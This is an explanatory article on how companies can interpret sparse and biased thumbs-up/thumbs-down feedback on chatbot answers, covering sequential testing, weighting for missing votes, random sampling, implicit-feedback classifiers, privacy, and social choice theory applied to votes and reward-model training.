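The company can stop the test when the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With 30 downvotes, that takes a split of at least 24 to 6. A standard test that looked only once, after 30 downvotes, would need a split of 21 to 9. The requirement here is stricter because the company can stop early. Because the test uses only the split, a busy weekend doesn't distort the result as long as it affects both versions equally.

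Netflix first releases new software to a random group of users and runs sequential tests on it. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that these tests have detected bugs and performance problems, and that their continuous monitoring lets the company stop a bad release automatically.

Sequential tests can also save time when a new version is good. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at Meta with one limit for launching a new version and another for abandoning it. If the result stays between the two limits, the test continues until a final deadline. The method would have shortened about 2,000 past experiments from a fixed 14 days to an average of about eight. Those experiments tracked an internal business measure, not user ratings.

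The Meta study also identifies two ways to lose this protection. One is to keep collecting data after the signal to abandon a version, which gives a bad version extra chances to reach the launch limit. The other is to treat each day's data as independent evidence, although many of the same users return each day. If the results from any two days had a correlation of 0.1, 14 days of data would contain only about as much information as six independent days.

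Sequential tests don't correct biased data. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a monitoring programme that uses health records, adopted them because it checked its data every week. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* recounts that in an early trial, an older whooping-cough vaccine appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures than its replacement. Earlier studies had led researchers to expect the opposite. They found that recorded seizure rates had changed over time, probably because data collection had improved. A chatbot company could be misled in the same way if it moved its thumbs-down button.

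### When to switch an action off

A reversible action, such as adding a warning to answers on a topic, may keep switching on and off if a single threshold controls it. Suppose the warning appears whenever at least 25 of the latest 100 votes on the topic are negative, and the true rate of negative votes is 25%. The count will typically vary by about four votes either side of 25, so the warning will come and go even though the true rate hasn't changed.

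Engineers usually solve this kind of problem by setting the "on" threshold higher than the "off" threshold. The product could add the warning at 30 downvotes and remove it only when the count falls below 20. Chance will then turn the warning on and off much less often. The drawback is that the warning stays up for a while after a real repair. If a fix cuts the true rate to 15%, it will take about 67 new votes for the count to fall from 30 to 20. A company that has tested the repair can reset the count instead of waiting.

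### How many answers it takes to compare models

Comparing whole models avoids the shortage of votes on individual answers, but low voting rates still limit what a company can detect. In an A/B test at Meta, about 0.1% of chatbot answers drew a heart reaction, and each version answered at least a million prompts. With a million prompts, a version would receive about 1,000 hearts. If q is the reaction rate and N is the number of prompts per version, the standard error of the difference between two rates is

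√(2q(1 − q) / N)

The standard error of the difference here is about 45 hearts per million prompts. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times that, or 88 hearts per million, which is a relative change of about 9%. Han and colleagues calculate that a change at least as large as one version's 9.7% increase would occur by chance 3.4% of the time if the versions were equally good, so the increase was barely significant.

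A real change of 9% would reach significance only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. Miller's rule of thumb for a better chance of detection is to collect about 16q(1 − q)/d² observations per version, where q is the reaction rate and d is the smallest difference in that rate worth detecting. At a reaction rate of 0.1%, detecting a relative change of 10% takes about 1.6 million prompts per version, and detecting a relative change of 1% takes about 160 million.

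Rare faults are very hard to see in overall ratings. If a new version ruins one answer in 100, and those answers lose all their hearts, the total number of hearts falls by 1%. Looking at the affected topic separately makes the relative change larger but leaves few votes. A topic that accounts for 1% of a million prompts would produce about ten hearts, and a fall from ten to five could easily be chance.

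A company needs far fewer answers to detect a change in a signal that occurs more often. At the 7% rate of negative replies in the Google study of coding conversations, it could detect a relative change of 10% with about 21,000 answers per version. This makes replies an attractive signal even though software sometimes misreads them.

The calculation for Meta's test treats every prompt as independent, although the company randomly assigned users, not prompts. Some users give hearts often and others never do. If each user sent ten prompts, and reactions to any two answers to the same user had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the result would nearly double and the 9.7% increase would no longer be significant. The test's larger increase, of 28%, would still be significant.

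### How drug regulators use volunteered reports

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, most cases go unreported, and regulators often don't know how many people took the drug. But regulators can still compare the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix about others.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, describe the standard method. Suppose a of the n reports about a drug mention a certain reaction, compared with c of the m reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

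(a/n) / (c/m)

A ratio of 1 means the reaction makes up the same share of reports for this drug as for others. Evans and colleagues flagged a drug and reaction for further study if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic was at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce.

The same calculation works for thumbs-down forms that ask for a reason. Suppose 12 of 200 complaints about drug-dose answers give the reason "unsafe", compared with 300 of 20,000 complaints about other topics. The shares are 6% and 1.5%, so the ratio is 4. The chi-squared statistic is about 26, and the topic passes all three tests with only 12 reports.

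This method removes one kind of selection bias. If people who ask about drug doses are twice as likely to complain about anything, both a and n double and the ratio stays the same. It doesn't help if a news story makes people look for unsafe answers in particular. The ratio also misses a general decline, because it stays the same when every kind of complaint about a topic doubles.

Evans and colleagues applied the rule to 15 new drugs with many reports in Britain and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying illness, and 17% needed further evaluation. Although most of the signals were not new discoveries, the rule narrowed a large database to about 80 signals to investigate.

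There is no single correct cut-off. A literature review in *Data Mining in Drug Safety* found that researchers had used minimum ratios of 1, 1.5 and 2. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that low thresholds can produce so many false signals that staff have less time for real ones, while high thresholds can delay or prevent discoveries. It recommends testing any rule on the database where it will be used. To limit false alarms, it recommends raising the minimum number of reports in preference to the minimum ratio, because a modest ratio may reflect a real but moderate risk.

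The agency recommends keeping a list of "designated medical events", serious conditions that medicines often cause, and giving reports of them priority whatever the ratio. This applies the cost-based threshold, since one report of such an event already implies a high chance of serious harm. An AI company could keep a similar list for complaints about problems such as encouragement of self-harm or instructions for mixing dangerous chemicals.

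A signal in this system starts an investigation. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a possible new link between a drug and a reaction and is strong enough to justify "verificatory action". Staff remove duplicate reports, check whether the side effect is already known, and look at its timing and other possible causes. If the signal still seems valid after these checks, an assigned regulator has 30 days to decide whether the EU's drug-safety committee should examine it. Even a confirmed signal does not mean that the drug caused the reaction.

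For a chatbot, the equivalent checks would be to read the conversations, remove repeat complaints from the same user, and ask the model the same questions again to see whether the fault recurs. The company could temporarily withdraw a dangerous answer during these checks and decide on a permanent fix once it knew the cause.

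## Can the missing votes be corrected for?

A company can correct for missing votes only if it knows, or is willing to assume, something about the users who didn't vote. Suppose a chatbot gives one answer to each user, 0.1% of users vote, and 80% of the votes are thumbs-ups. If the votes are honest, 0.08% of users were satisfied and 0.02% were not. Based on the votes alone, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.08%, if every silent user was unhappy, to 99.98%, if they were all happy.

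In general, if r is the voting rate and u is the positive share of votes, the true share lies between these two worst-case bounds:

ru and ru + (1 − r)

The gap between the bounds is 1 − r, the share of users who did not vote. Having ten times as many users would not change the gap if the same share voted. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the general point that only a different and better type of data helps, such as data with fewer missing answers. The statistician William Cochran used such bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were so wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of these bounds in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

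A company can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much a user's opinion affects the chance of voting. If satisfied and dissatisfied users' chances of voting differ by at most a factor of ten, 80% approval among voters means that between 29% and 98% of all users are satisfied. If they differ by at most a factor of two, the range is 67% to 89%.

Inferring a trend in satisfaction from votes also requires assuming that the voting rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users stay in the same ratio. *Who's in Charge?* reports that 75.7% of a sample of thumbs votes on Claude's answers were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. The paper treats such trends as informative, but if dissatisfied users had become 13% more likely to vote, that alone would have produced the fall.

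### Weighting the votes

Inverse propensity scoring corrects for uneven voting by giving more weight to votes from groups that seldom vote. The propensity of an answer is its chance of getting a vote. An answer with a 2% chance gets a vote one time in 50, so each vote of that kind stands for 50 answers. If yᵢ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, pᵢ is the propensity, and N is the number of answers, the estimated share of satisfied users is

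(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

where the sum covers only the answers with votes. Here is an example with 100,000 answers on two topics.

| Topic | Answers | Chance of a vote | Thumbs-ups | Thumbs-downs | Weight per vote | Weighted thumbs-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50,000 | 2% | 600 | 400 | 50 | 30,000 |
| Recipes | 50,000 | 0.2% | 90 | 10 | 500 | 45,000 |

The raw approval rate is 690 out of 1,100, or 63%, because most of the votes are about coding. The weighted estimate is 75,000 out of 100,000, or 75%.

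In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues tested the weighting method on film ratings. They used a model to fill in every missing rating in a real data set, then hid about 95% of the ratings, with high ratings much more likely to stay visible. They then scored two sets of predictions, one that mistook some one-star films for five-star films and another that mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Calculated from the visible ratings alone, they were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked better. Weighting the visible ratings recovered the true errors almost exactly.

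The researchers had set the propensities themselves in that test, but with real ratings they had to estimate them. On the data from LaunchCast, Yahoo's radio service, weighting cut the average error in predicting ratings of random songs from 1.15 stars to 0.81. They also asked 290 paid online workers to shop for a coat, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. In that experiment, weighting reduced the error only from 0.92 to 0.86.

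Post-stratification is a related but simpler method. The company divides answers into groups, calculates approval within each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of all answers. In the example, coding has 60% approval and recipes have 90%, and each makes up half of the answers, so the result is again 75%.

Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts the user's opinion of every answer, including those without votes. The company averages the predictions and then uses the weighted votes to correct their errors. If fᵢ is the prediction for answer i, the estimate is

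(1/N) × [Σ fᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/pᵢ]

where the first sum covers all answers and the second covers only those with votes. Suppose the model crudely predicts 70% satisfaction everywhere. The predictions add up to 70,000 satisfied users. The coding votes show that the model is 10 points too high, which takes off 5,000, and the recipe votes show that it is 20 points too low, which adds 10,000. The total is 75,000, the right answer. Had the predictions been right and the propensities wrong, the errors would have averaged zero and the total would still have been right. The method needs only one of the two to be correct, hence its name.

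All these estimates become unstable when some propensities are tiny. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 answers are about legal questions, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a vote. On average they produce one vote, which counts for all 10,000. If that vote is a thumbs-up, the weighted estimate rises by ten points. There is also a 37% chance that nobody votes on a legal answer. The company can cap the weights to reduce this noise, but that adds bias because legal questions are then undercounted. If the propensity is zero, as for users of a phone app without thumbs buttons, no weight can make up for the missing votes.

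### When opinion itself decides who votes

Propensities based on topic correct for missing votes only if satisfied and dissatisfied users with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to vote. The other methods rely on the same assumption when they use the same information, and it is doubtful for complaints.

The earlier chatbot had 900,000 satisfied users, who cast 900 thumbs-ups, and 100,000 dissatisfied users, who cast 1,000 thumbs-downs. If all its answers are on one topic, every vote gets the same weight and approval stays at 47%. Post-stratification has only one group to work with and gives the same result. Doubly robust estimation fails as well, because a model trained on these votes predicts 47% approval. The correct weights are 1,000 for a thumbs-up and 100 for a thumbs-down, but to calculate them the company would have to know how many users were satisfied, which is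 what it was trying to find out.

On LaunchCast, Schnabel and colleagues could let the weights depend on the rating itself because listeners had also rated random songs on request. They used 5% of those requested ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the propensities. A company with a sample like that can estimate overall satisfaction directly from it. The weights still let the company use its much larger collection of volunteered votes for finer questions, such as which topics have problems.

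Morandi and Viswanathan simulated the problem with about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored. They treated the scores as the truth, which made 62.5% of the answers good, and generated votes with different amounts of bias. The table shows how far each estimate was from the truth.

| Voting by dissatisfied users, compared with satisfied users on the same topic | Raw approval | Weighting by topic | Model with assumed voting rates |
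|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| Up to 3 times as likely | 18.0 points | 11.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Up to 10 times as likely | 36.3 points | 24.6 points | 7.7 points |
| Up to 30 times as likely | 43.0 points | 31.2 points | 12.9 points |

Weighting worked almost perfectly when only the topic affected whether users voted, but poorly when their opinion of the answer also affected it. The model in the last column did better in the second case because it started from the assumption that satisfied users vote about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with wide margins around both figures. When opinion did not affect voting, this assumption made the model's estimate worse than the raw approval rate.

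The test also favoured the model, because the simulated voting rates for satisfied users averaged 7%, the figure the model assumed. For real products, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest provisionally supposing that half of users are satisfied, then choosing the two assumptions to fit the company's own vote counts. They argue that the wide margins keep this from being circular. But assumptions chosen this way match the counts exactly at 50% satisfaction, whatever the true figure is, so they pull the estimate towards 50%. A company can use the model to see how its conclusions depend on its assumptions, but the model can't replace information about users who don't vote.

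### Asking a random sample

The most direct way to get that information is to pick users at random and ask them. The company sets each person's chance of being asked for these population-sampled ratings, so it doesn't have to estimate that chance. People who never noticed the thumbs buttons are as likely to be asked as people who complain every day. Because heavy users see more answers, the company should pick answers at random to estimate the share that are good, and users at random to estimate the share who are satisfied.

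The sample can be small, since a thousand replies give a margin of error of about three percentage points. This matters because frequent requests for ratings can make users less satisfied, according to earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). A chatbot with a million users that asked 2,000 of them a week would ask each person about once in ten years. It could also wait a week before asking, so that some users would have had time to find out that the advice they got was wrong.

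Both the raters and the items have to be chosen at random. LaunchCast's researchers chose the songs at random, but the listeners had joined the study by clicking a link. One of X's Community Notes filters goes further by relying on randomly invited raters.

Random selection decides who gets the question, but users still decide whether to reply. Suppose a company asks 1,000 users, 600 reply, and 480 of those are satisfied. The worst-case bounds are 48% and 88%, which is far narrower than for thumbs votes but still wide. With only 50 replies, 40 of them positive, the bounds would be 4% and 99%. Rates that low are realistic. The coding agent OpenHands asks users for a rating after every task, and only about 5% of interactions receive one, as Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) report in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*

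Survey organisations mostly handle nonresponse by weighting the replies they get, on the assumption that nonresponse is random. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls this assumption implausible for voluntary surveys. The assumption is more reasonable for some kinds of missing data than for others. In an HIV study in Malawi, some test results were missing because of careless data collection, which was presumably unrelated to whether the person was infected. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows that separating out such cases narrows the bounds. If a server fault had stopped the question from reaching 200 of the 400 silent users in the example, the company could leave those 200 out, and the bounds would become 60% and 85%.

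Following up with the people who didn't reply narrows the bounds further. Suppose the company picks 100 of the original 400 silent users at random and tries harder to reach them, by telephone or with a payment. Eighty reply, and 40 of them are satisfied. Apart from sampling error, overall satisfaction is now between 64% and 72%. Only 80 more replies help this much because they come from the group the company knew nothing about. Another 80 ratings from volunteers would have added almost no information about that group.

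Payment can bring in lukewarm users who have no other reason to reply. The company should offer it only to people it has already selected, since an open offer attracts whoever wants the money. Some paid users will click anything to finish, so the company also needs to detect careless replies, for example by asking the same question twice.

A random sample is good for measuring satisfaction but poor for finding rare faults. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of including one. Volunteered reports are better for finding such faults, despite their bias, because they come from the whole user base.

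### Reading silent users' opinions from their behaviour

Companies can also infer opinions from what users do and write, but behaviour has selection bias too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of copying an answer. Users often copy a useful factual answer into a document but seldom copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it. A company that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will therefore underrate replies in casual conversation.

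Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate whether the user liked an answer and another to estimate whether the user would have acted on that opinion. In tests with simulated feedback on three data sets, their method predicted the true preferences better than treating silence as dislike. On one set, it explained 79% of the variation in preferences, compared with 55%. By the same measure, standard inverse propensity scoring did worse than no correction on one set, and doubly robust estimation did worse on two. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if both models' estimates are correct, but a company can't check that from real users' behaviour alone.

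A user's written reply can reveal more than a click, and software seems to interpret replies well when people other than the user judge the result. In *Reading Between the Lines*, the Google study of a coding assistant, a language model's labels matched those of two researchers in 75% of sampled messages. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports that manual reviews agreed with a model's satisfaction scores in over 87% of cases. In both studies, however, the human judges read the same text as the model, so neither figure measures how often the judges were right about what the user thought.

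Studies that ask the users themselves get much weaker results. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick out the messages users sent after an answer that dissatisfied them. It used 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked those answers. Such answers preceded 17.8% of the 824 user messages. The researchers scored each method by the share of its flagged messages that did follow such an answer, averaged over stricter and looser settings. The best method scored about 33% and GPT-5.1 about 26%, compared with 17.8% for random guessing.

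Newer models may do better, but some messages contain little to go on. One user asked for an Instagram profile for an Apple Watch shop, then wrote only "SHORTER", which was a complaint but could have been an ordinary next step. The signs of dissatisfaction also seem to differ between languages. Repeating a request could indicate dissatisfaction in English, but in one Japanese conversation a user corrected the chatbot and restated the request without being dissatisfied. The Japanese data covered only 26 conversations, so this example is a reason for caution but can't support a general claim about Japanese speakers.

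Comparisons with explicit ratings are also discouraging. In the Google study, developers gave thumbs votes on about 200 answers, but for most of these they either wrote nothing more or wrote something the software considered neutral. Only 32 answers had both a vote and a reply that the software labelled positive or negative. For those, the two tended to agree, with a correlation of about 0.5. At OpenHands, scores from language models that read entire sessions had a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.23 with users' star ratings. A smaller model trained on features such as the user's tone and whether the code was saved to a shared repository reached 0.29.

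If a classifier's error rates are known, a company can correct its totals. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 61% of the messages GPT-4o-mini flagged as feedback really were feedback, and the model caught 36% of all the feedback in the conversations. At those rates, a thousand flagged messages would include 610 real feedback messages, and the conversations would contain about 1,700. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same, and a new model version could change both how and how often people complain.

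Even a perfect classifier would miss users who leave without replying to the AI's answer. About a third of the conversations in the Google study ended after one prompt, some because the users had what they needed and others because they had given up.

Classifiers can still make estimates from a sample of ratings more precise. Chen and colleagues predicted ratings for unrated OpenHands sessions and used the actual ratings to correct the predictions, much as in doubly robust estimation. When they compared two Claude models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in satisfaction shrank from [−4.0%, 11.8%] to [2.0%, 8.1%]. Across four comparisons, intervals became about 40% narrower on average. Most companies should expect a smaller improvement, because by the usual formula for this method, that much narrowing requires a correlation of about 0.8 between predicted and actual ratings, and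 the overall correlation measured was 0.29.

The method also assumes that sessions with and without ratings are alike. Chen and colleagues compared them on 15 features and found only one moderate difference, that users who gave ratings sent more messages. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't show whether satisfied users were more likely to give a rating. Combining predictions with a random sample that has a high response rate would largely avoid this problem.

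Replies are more valuable for finding and repairing faults than for measuring satisfaction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked language models to improve answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint. A larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Another model graded the fixes, and its grades agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. But the pattern was the same when the researchers planted the errors themselves, and in that test the model's grades agreed strongly with the human ones.

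When only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem, a model acting as judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the larger model's answers and 54% for the smaller one's. A company that replaced user feedback with an AI judge could therefore overlook faults that its users had pointed out.

### The privacy objection

Users who click thumbs-down choose to tell the company something. Silent users have not chosen to, and may be avoiding a vote because it allows the company to store or train on the conversation. Analysing their messages for signs of dissatisfaction overrides that decision. Other signals are even less obvious to the user. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* studies mouse movements, which websites can already record on a large scale, and eye tracking, which is not yet widely available.

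One response is to remove identifying details. Microsoft's *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction* analyses conversations with Copilot in Bing that the company describes as anonymous and free of personal information. Removing these details lowers the risk of exposing users, but it doesn't give them a say in the analysis.

Another option is to classify conversations on the user's own device and send the company only the label. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a locally run Llama model correctly identified the topic of 77% of test conversations, compared with 81% and 84% for two OpenAI models. However, topics are probably easier to recognise than dissatisfaction. The Llama model also has 70 billion parameters, which makes it too large for an ordinary phone.

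A company can also ask users for permission, as OpenHands did. This addresses the objection most directly, but it brings back selection bias, because users who agree to the analysis may differ from those who refuse.

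## What does social choice theory say about combining users' votes?

Even if every user gave an honest rating, a company would have to decide what to do when users disagreed. Social choice theory, a field that spans economics, mathematics and political science, is the study of rules for group decisions. Researchers work out which rules meet given standards of fairness and which ones voters can manipulate. Most of the classic results concern elections, and only some carry over to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

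### What kind of ballot a thumbs vote is

A thumbs vote is closest to approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of candidates and the one with the most approvals wins. Neither ballot records a ranking or how strongly the voter feels. A user who gives two answers a thumbs-up hasn't shown which one they prefer, and a thumbs-down for a clumsy sentence counts as much as one for recommending a dangerous drug dose.

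Thumbs-up ratings differ from approval ballots mainly in what abstention means. On an approval ballot, a blank next to a candidate means that the voter doesn't approve, but a chatbot user who gives no rating may well be satisfied. *CharacterFlywheel* counts a missing thumbs-up as a zero, which in effect treats silent users as if they had cast an approval ballot and left it blank.

Whether a user votes may indicate how strongly they feel, since people with strong opinions are more likely to vote. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe an earlier result for a simple case in which each person's chance of voting for an option equals the benefit they would get from it. The number of votes is then an unbiased estimate of the total benefit. Similarly, if a user who suffers ten times as much harm is ten times as likely to click thumbs-down, the number of thumbs-downs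 tracks total harm. Selective voting, which distorts approval rates, would then help measure harm. But real users are unlikely to vote in exact proportion to the harm they suffer, and those who don't notice the harm won't vote at all.

### Choosing between two options

When there are only two options, such as keeping or withdrawing an answer, there is a strong case for majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie.

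Companies often have good reasons to break these conditions in their feedback systems. A product that withdraws an answer once the chance of a fault passes 20% treats keeping and withdrawing differently, because wrongly keeping an answer and wrongly withdrawing one do different amounts of harm. A company that gives extra weight to groups that seldom vote doesn't treat all voters alike. May's theorem also counts people who don't vote as indifferent, which many silent users are not. The theorem is therefore no reason for a company to wait until half the votes are negative before it acts.

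The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem supports majority rule on different grounds, for questions that have a right answer, such as whether a chatbot's claim is true. If each voter is right more than half the time and voters make mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

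Both assumptions are doubtful for chatbots. Independence fails if users can see a running score, or if they share a misconception that the chatbot repeats. Competence fails for errors that most users can't spot. If 70% of readers believe a fluent but false answer, a majority of 101 voters will almost certainly approve it, and adding voters makes this even more likely.

Votes can still expose such errors if the company doesn't require a majority and false answers draw more downvotes than sound ones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that input from diverse people makes important problems less likely to go unnoticed. With a chatbot, that benefit depends on somebody reading the minority's complaints.

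### Choosing among three or more options

With three options, reasonable voting rules can produce different results from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Here the voters are users who rank three versions of a chatbot.

| Number of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
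| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives a version two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the version with the fewest first places, here C, and passes its votes to those users' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the versions two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), which is a cycle. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these results, A over B, so B wins.

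In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which the group's ranking always follows one person's, can meet three conditions. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. It must rank A above B whenever everyone does. Its order of A and B must also depend only on how individuals order those two.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to thumbs votes, because they aren't rankings. If users judge each version separately, approval rates always produce a consistent order, and votes on C don't affect the order of A and B. But the winner depends on how demanding users are. If each of the 23 users gave a thumbs-up only to their favourite, B would win with nine approvals. If they approved everything except their last choice, C would win with 19. Users may also become more demanding after trying a better version,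 and then C does affect how A and B score.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences, provided that three or more outcomes are possible, voters may hold any ranking, and the rule doesn't rely on chance. Under instant runoff, for example, A wins the election above, which is the worst outcome for the nine users who rank B first. If two of them put C first instead, B is eliminated and C beats A.

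A user voting on whether a product should keep or withdraw a single answer has no incentive to vote insincerely, because there are only two outcomes. If versions A, B and C compete on approval rates, someone who likes B best but finds C acceptable could downvote C to help B. This is hard to do in an A/B test, where each user sees only one version. But as Conitzer and colleagues point out, a company often can't guarantee that voters will stay unaware of the voting rule or of other people's preferences.

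Users can even get a worse result by voting honestly than by not voting, a problem known as the no-show paradox. If four of the nine users who prefer B had not voted, instant runoff would have eliminated B first, and A, their least favourite version, would have lost to C by 11 to 8 instead of winning.

A simple count of thumbs votes avoids this paradox, but requiring a minimum number of votes can bring it back. Suppose a product reruns any answer that has at least 20 votes, at least half of them negative. If an answer has 19 votes, ten of them negative, a thumbs-up from a satisfied user brings the total to 20 and triggers a rerun. The company could fix this by requiring at least ten downvotes instead of 20 total votes, so that a thumbs-up could never trigger a rerun.

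### Ratings on a scale

Some feedback forms ask for a score, which users can exaggerate in a way they can't exaggerate a thumbs vote. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. Their honest ratings average 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted. The median, or middle rating, stays at 6 whether they report 3 or 0.

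Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a median resists misreporting whenever each voter has one ideal point on the scale and wants the result as close to it as possible. This assumption is plausible for settings such as the length or formality of a chatbot's answers. With thumbs votes, the median is the majority's vote, so using it adds nothing.

Exaggerating a rating has little effect on the median, because the median doesn't depend on how far each rating lies from the middle. For the same reason, the median can fail to reflect severe harm reported by a minority of users. If 51 users rate a behaviour 7 and 49 rate it 0, the median is 7.

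### When most users gain a little and a few lose a lot

Suppose a chatbot gives calorie counts only on request, and the company is considering adding them to every answer about food. Of 1,000 users, 950 would find this slightly useful, a gain of one point each. The other 50 are recovering from eating disorders, and the change would harm them. The company could decide in several ways:

- Majority rule adds the counts if more users gain than lose.
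- An average adds them if the total gain is larger than the total loss.
- A veto adds them only if most of the 50 affected users agree.
- A worst-group rule picks whichever design is better for the group that is worst off under it.

The table compares these rules in three cases. In the third, 20 of the 950 users have diabetes and misjudge their insulin doses under the current design, which puts them 40 points below everyone else. The new design would raise them to zero.

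| Case | Majority | Average | Veto | Worst-group rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 users lose 5 points each | Add | Add (total +700) | Don't add | Don't add |
| The 50 users lose 30 points each | Add | Don't add (total −550) | Don't add | Don't add |
| The 50 lose 30 points each, and 20 others gain 40 | Add | Add (total +230) | Don't add | Add |

Majority rule counts votes regardless of how badly the change harms the 50 users. Averaging includes the size of the harm, but the decision changes when the loss passes 19 points per person, so somebody has to judge how many small conveniences are worth one relapse. A veto protects the affected group even against a trivial nuisance, and in the third case it leaves people with diabetes in greater danger. The worst-group rule takes that danger into account, but the result would be the same whether the change helped two people with diabetes or 200.

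Designers of systems that recommend one item, such as a film, to a whole group face the same choice. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) lists the rules they use, including the sum of all ratings, the number of ratings above a cut-off, and "least misery", which picks the item with the highest minimum rating. Bridging rules, which reward approval from users who usually disagree, are another option.

The company could also combine two of these principles. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise average welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose. With a limit of 10 points, the company would add the calorie counts in the first case but not in the second. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible is a special case of this method.

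Thumbs votes supply enough information only for majority rule. A veto requires the company to know who belongs to the affected group. An average requires it to measure gains and losses on a common scale, and a worst-group rule requires both. An anonymous count shows the harm to the 50 users as 5% disapproval, the same result as if 50 people had disliked the layout.

### How training combines raters who disagree

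A developer who trains a reward model on many people's comparisons is applying a voting rule, usually without choosing one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard training method ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating another response picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

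The result follows because training adjusts each response's score until the average win rate that the model predicts for it equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

A reward model trained on comparisons by the 23 users above would therefore put C first, even though a majority prefers B to C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that Borda favours responses that are broadly acceptable over responses with strong but narrower support. Critics object that this helps bland answers. Many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict, so responses are ranked by how many majority contests they win. The three versions would then tie with one win each.

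The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies, which are common among generated answers. Suppose a developer adds a paraphrase of B to the election, and the users split 12 to 11 over which wording they prefer. Every option gains a point from each user who ranks it above the paraphrase. The preferred wording of B now has 36 points and C has 35, so B wins even though no one has changed their mind about A, B or C. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. The developer has to choose how to measure similarity.

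Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In their main example, a company asks high-school students whether they want a college-admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who needed the information.

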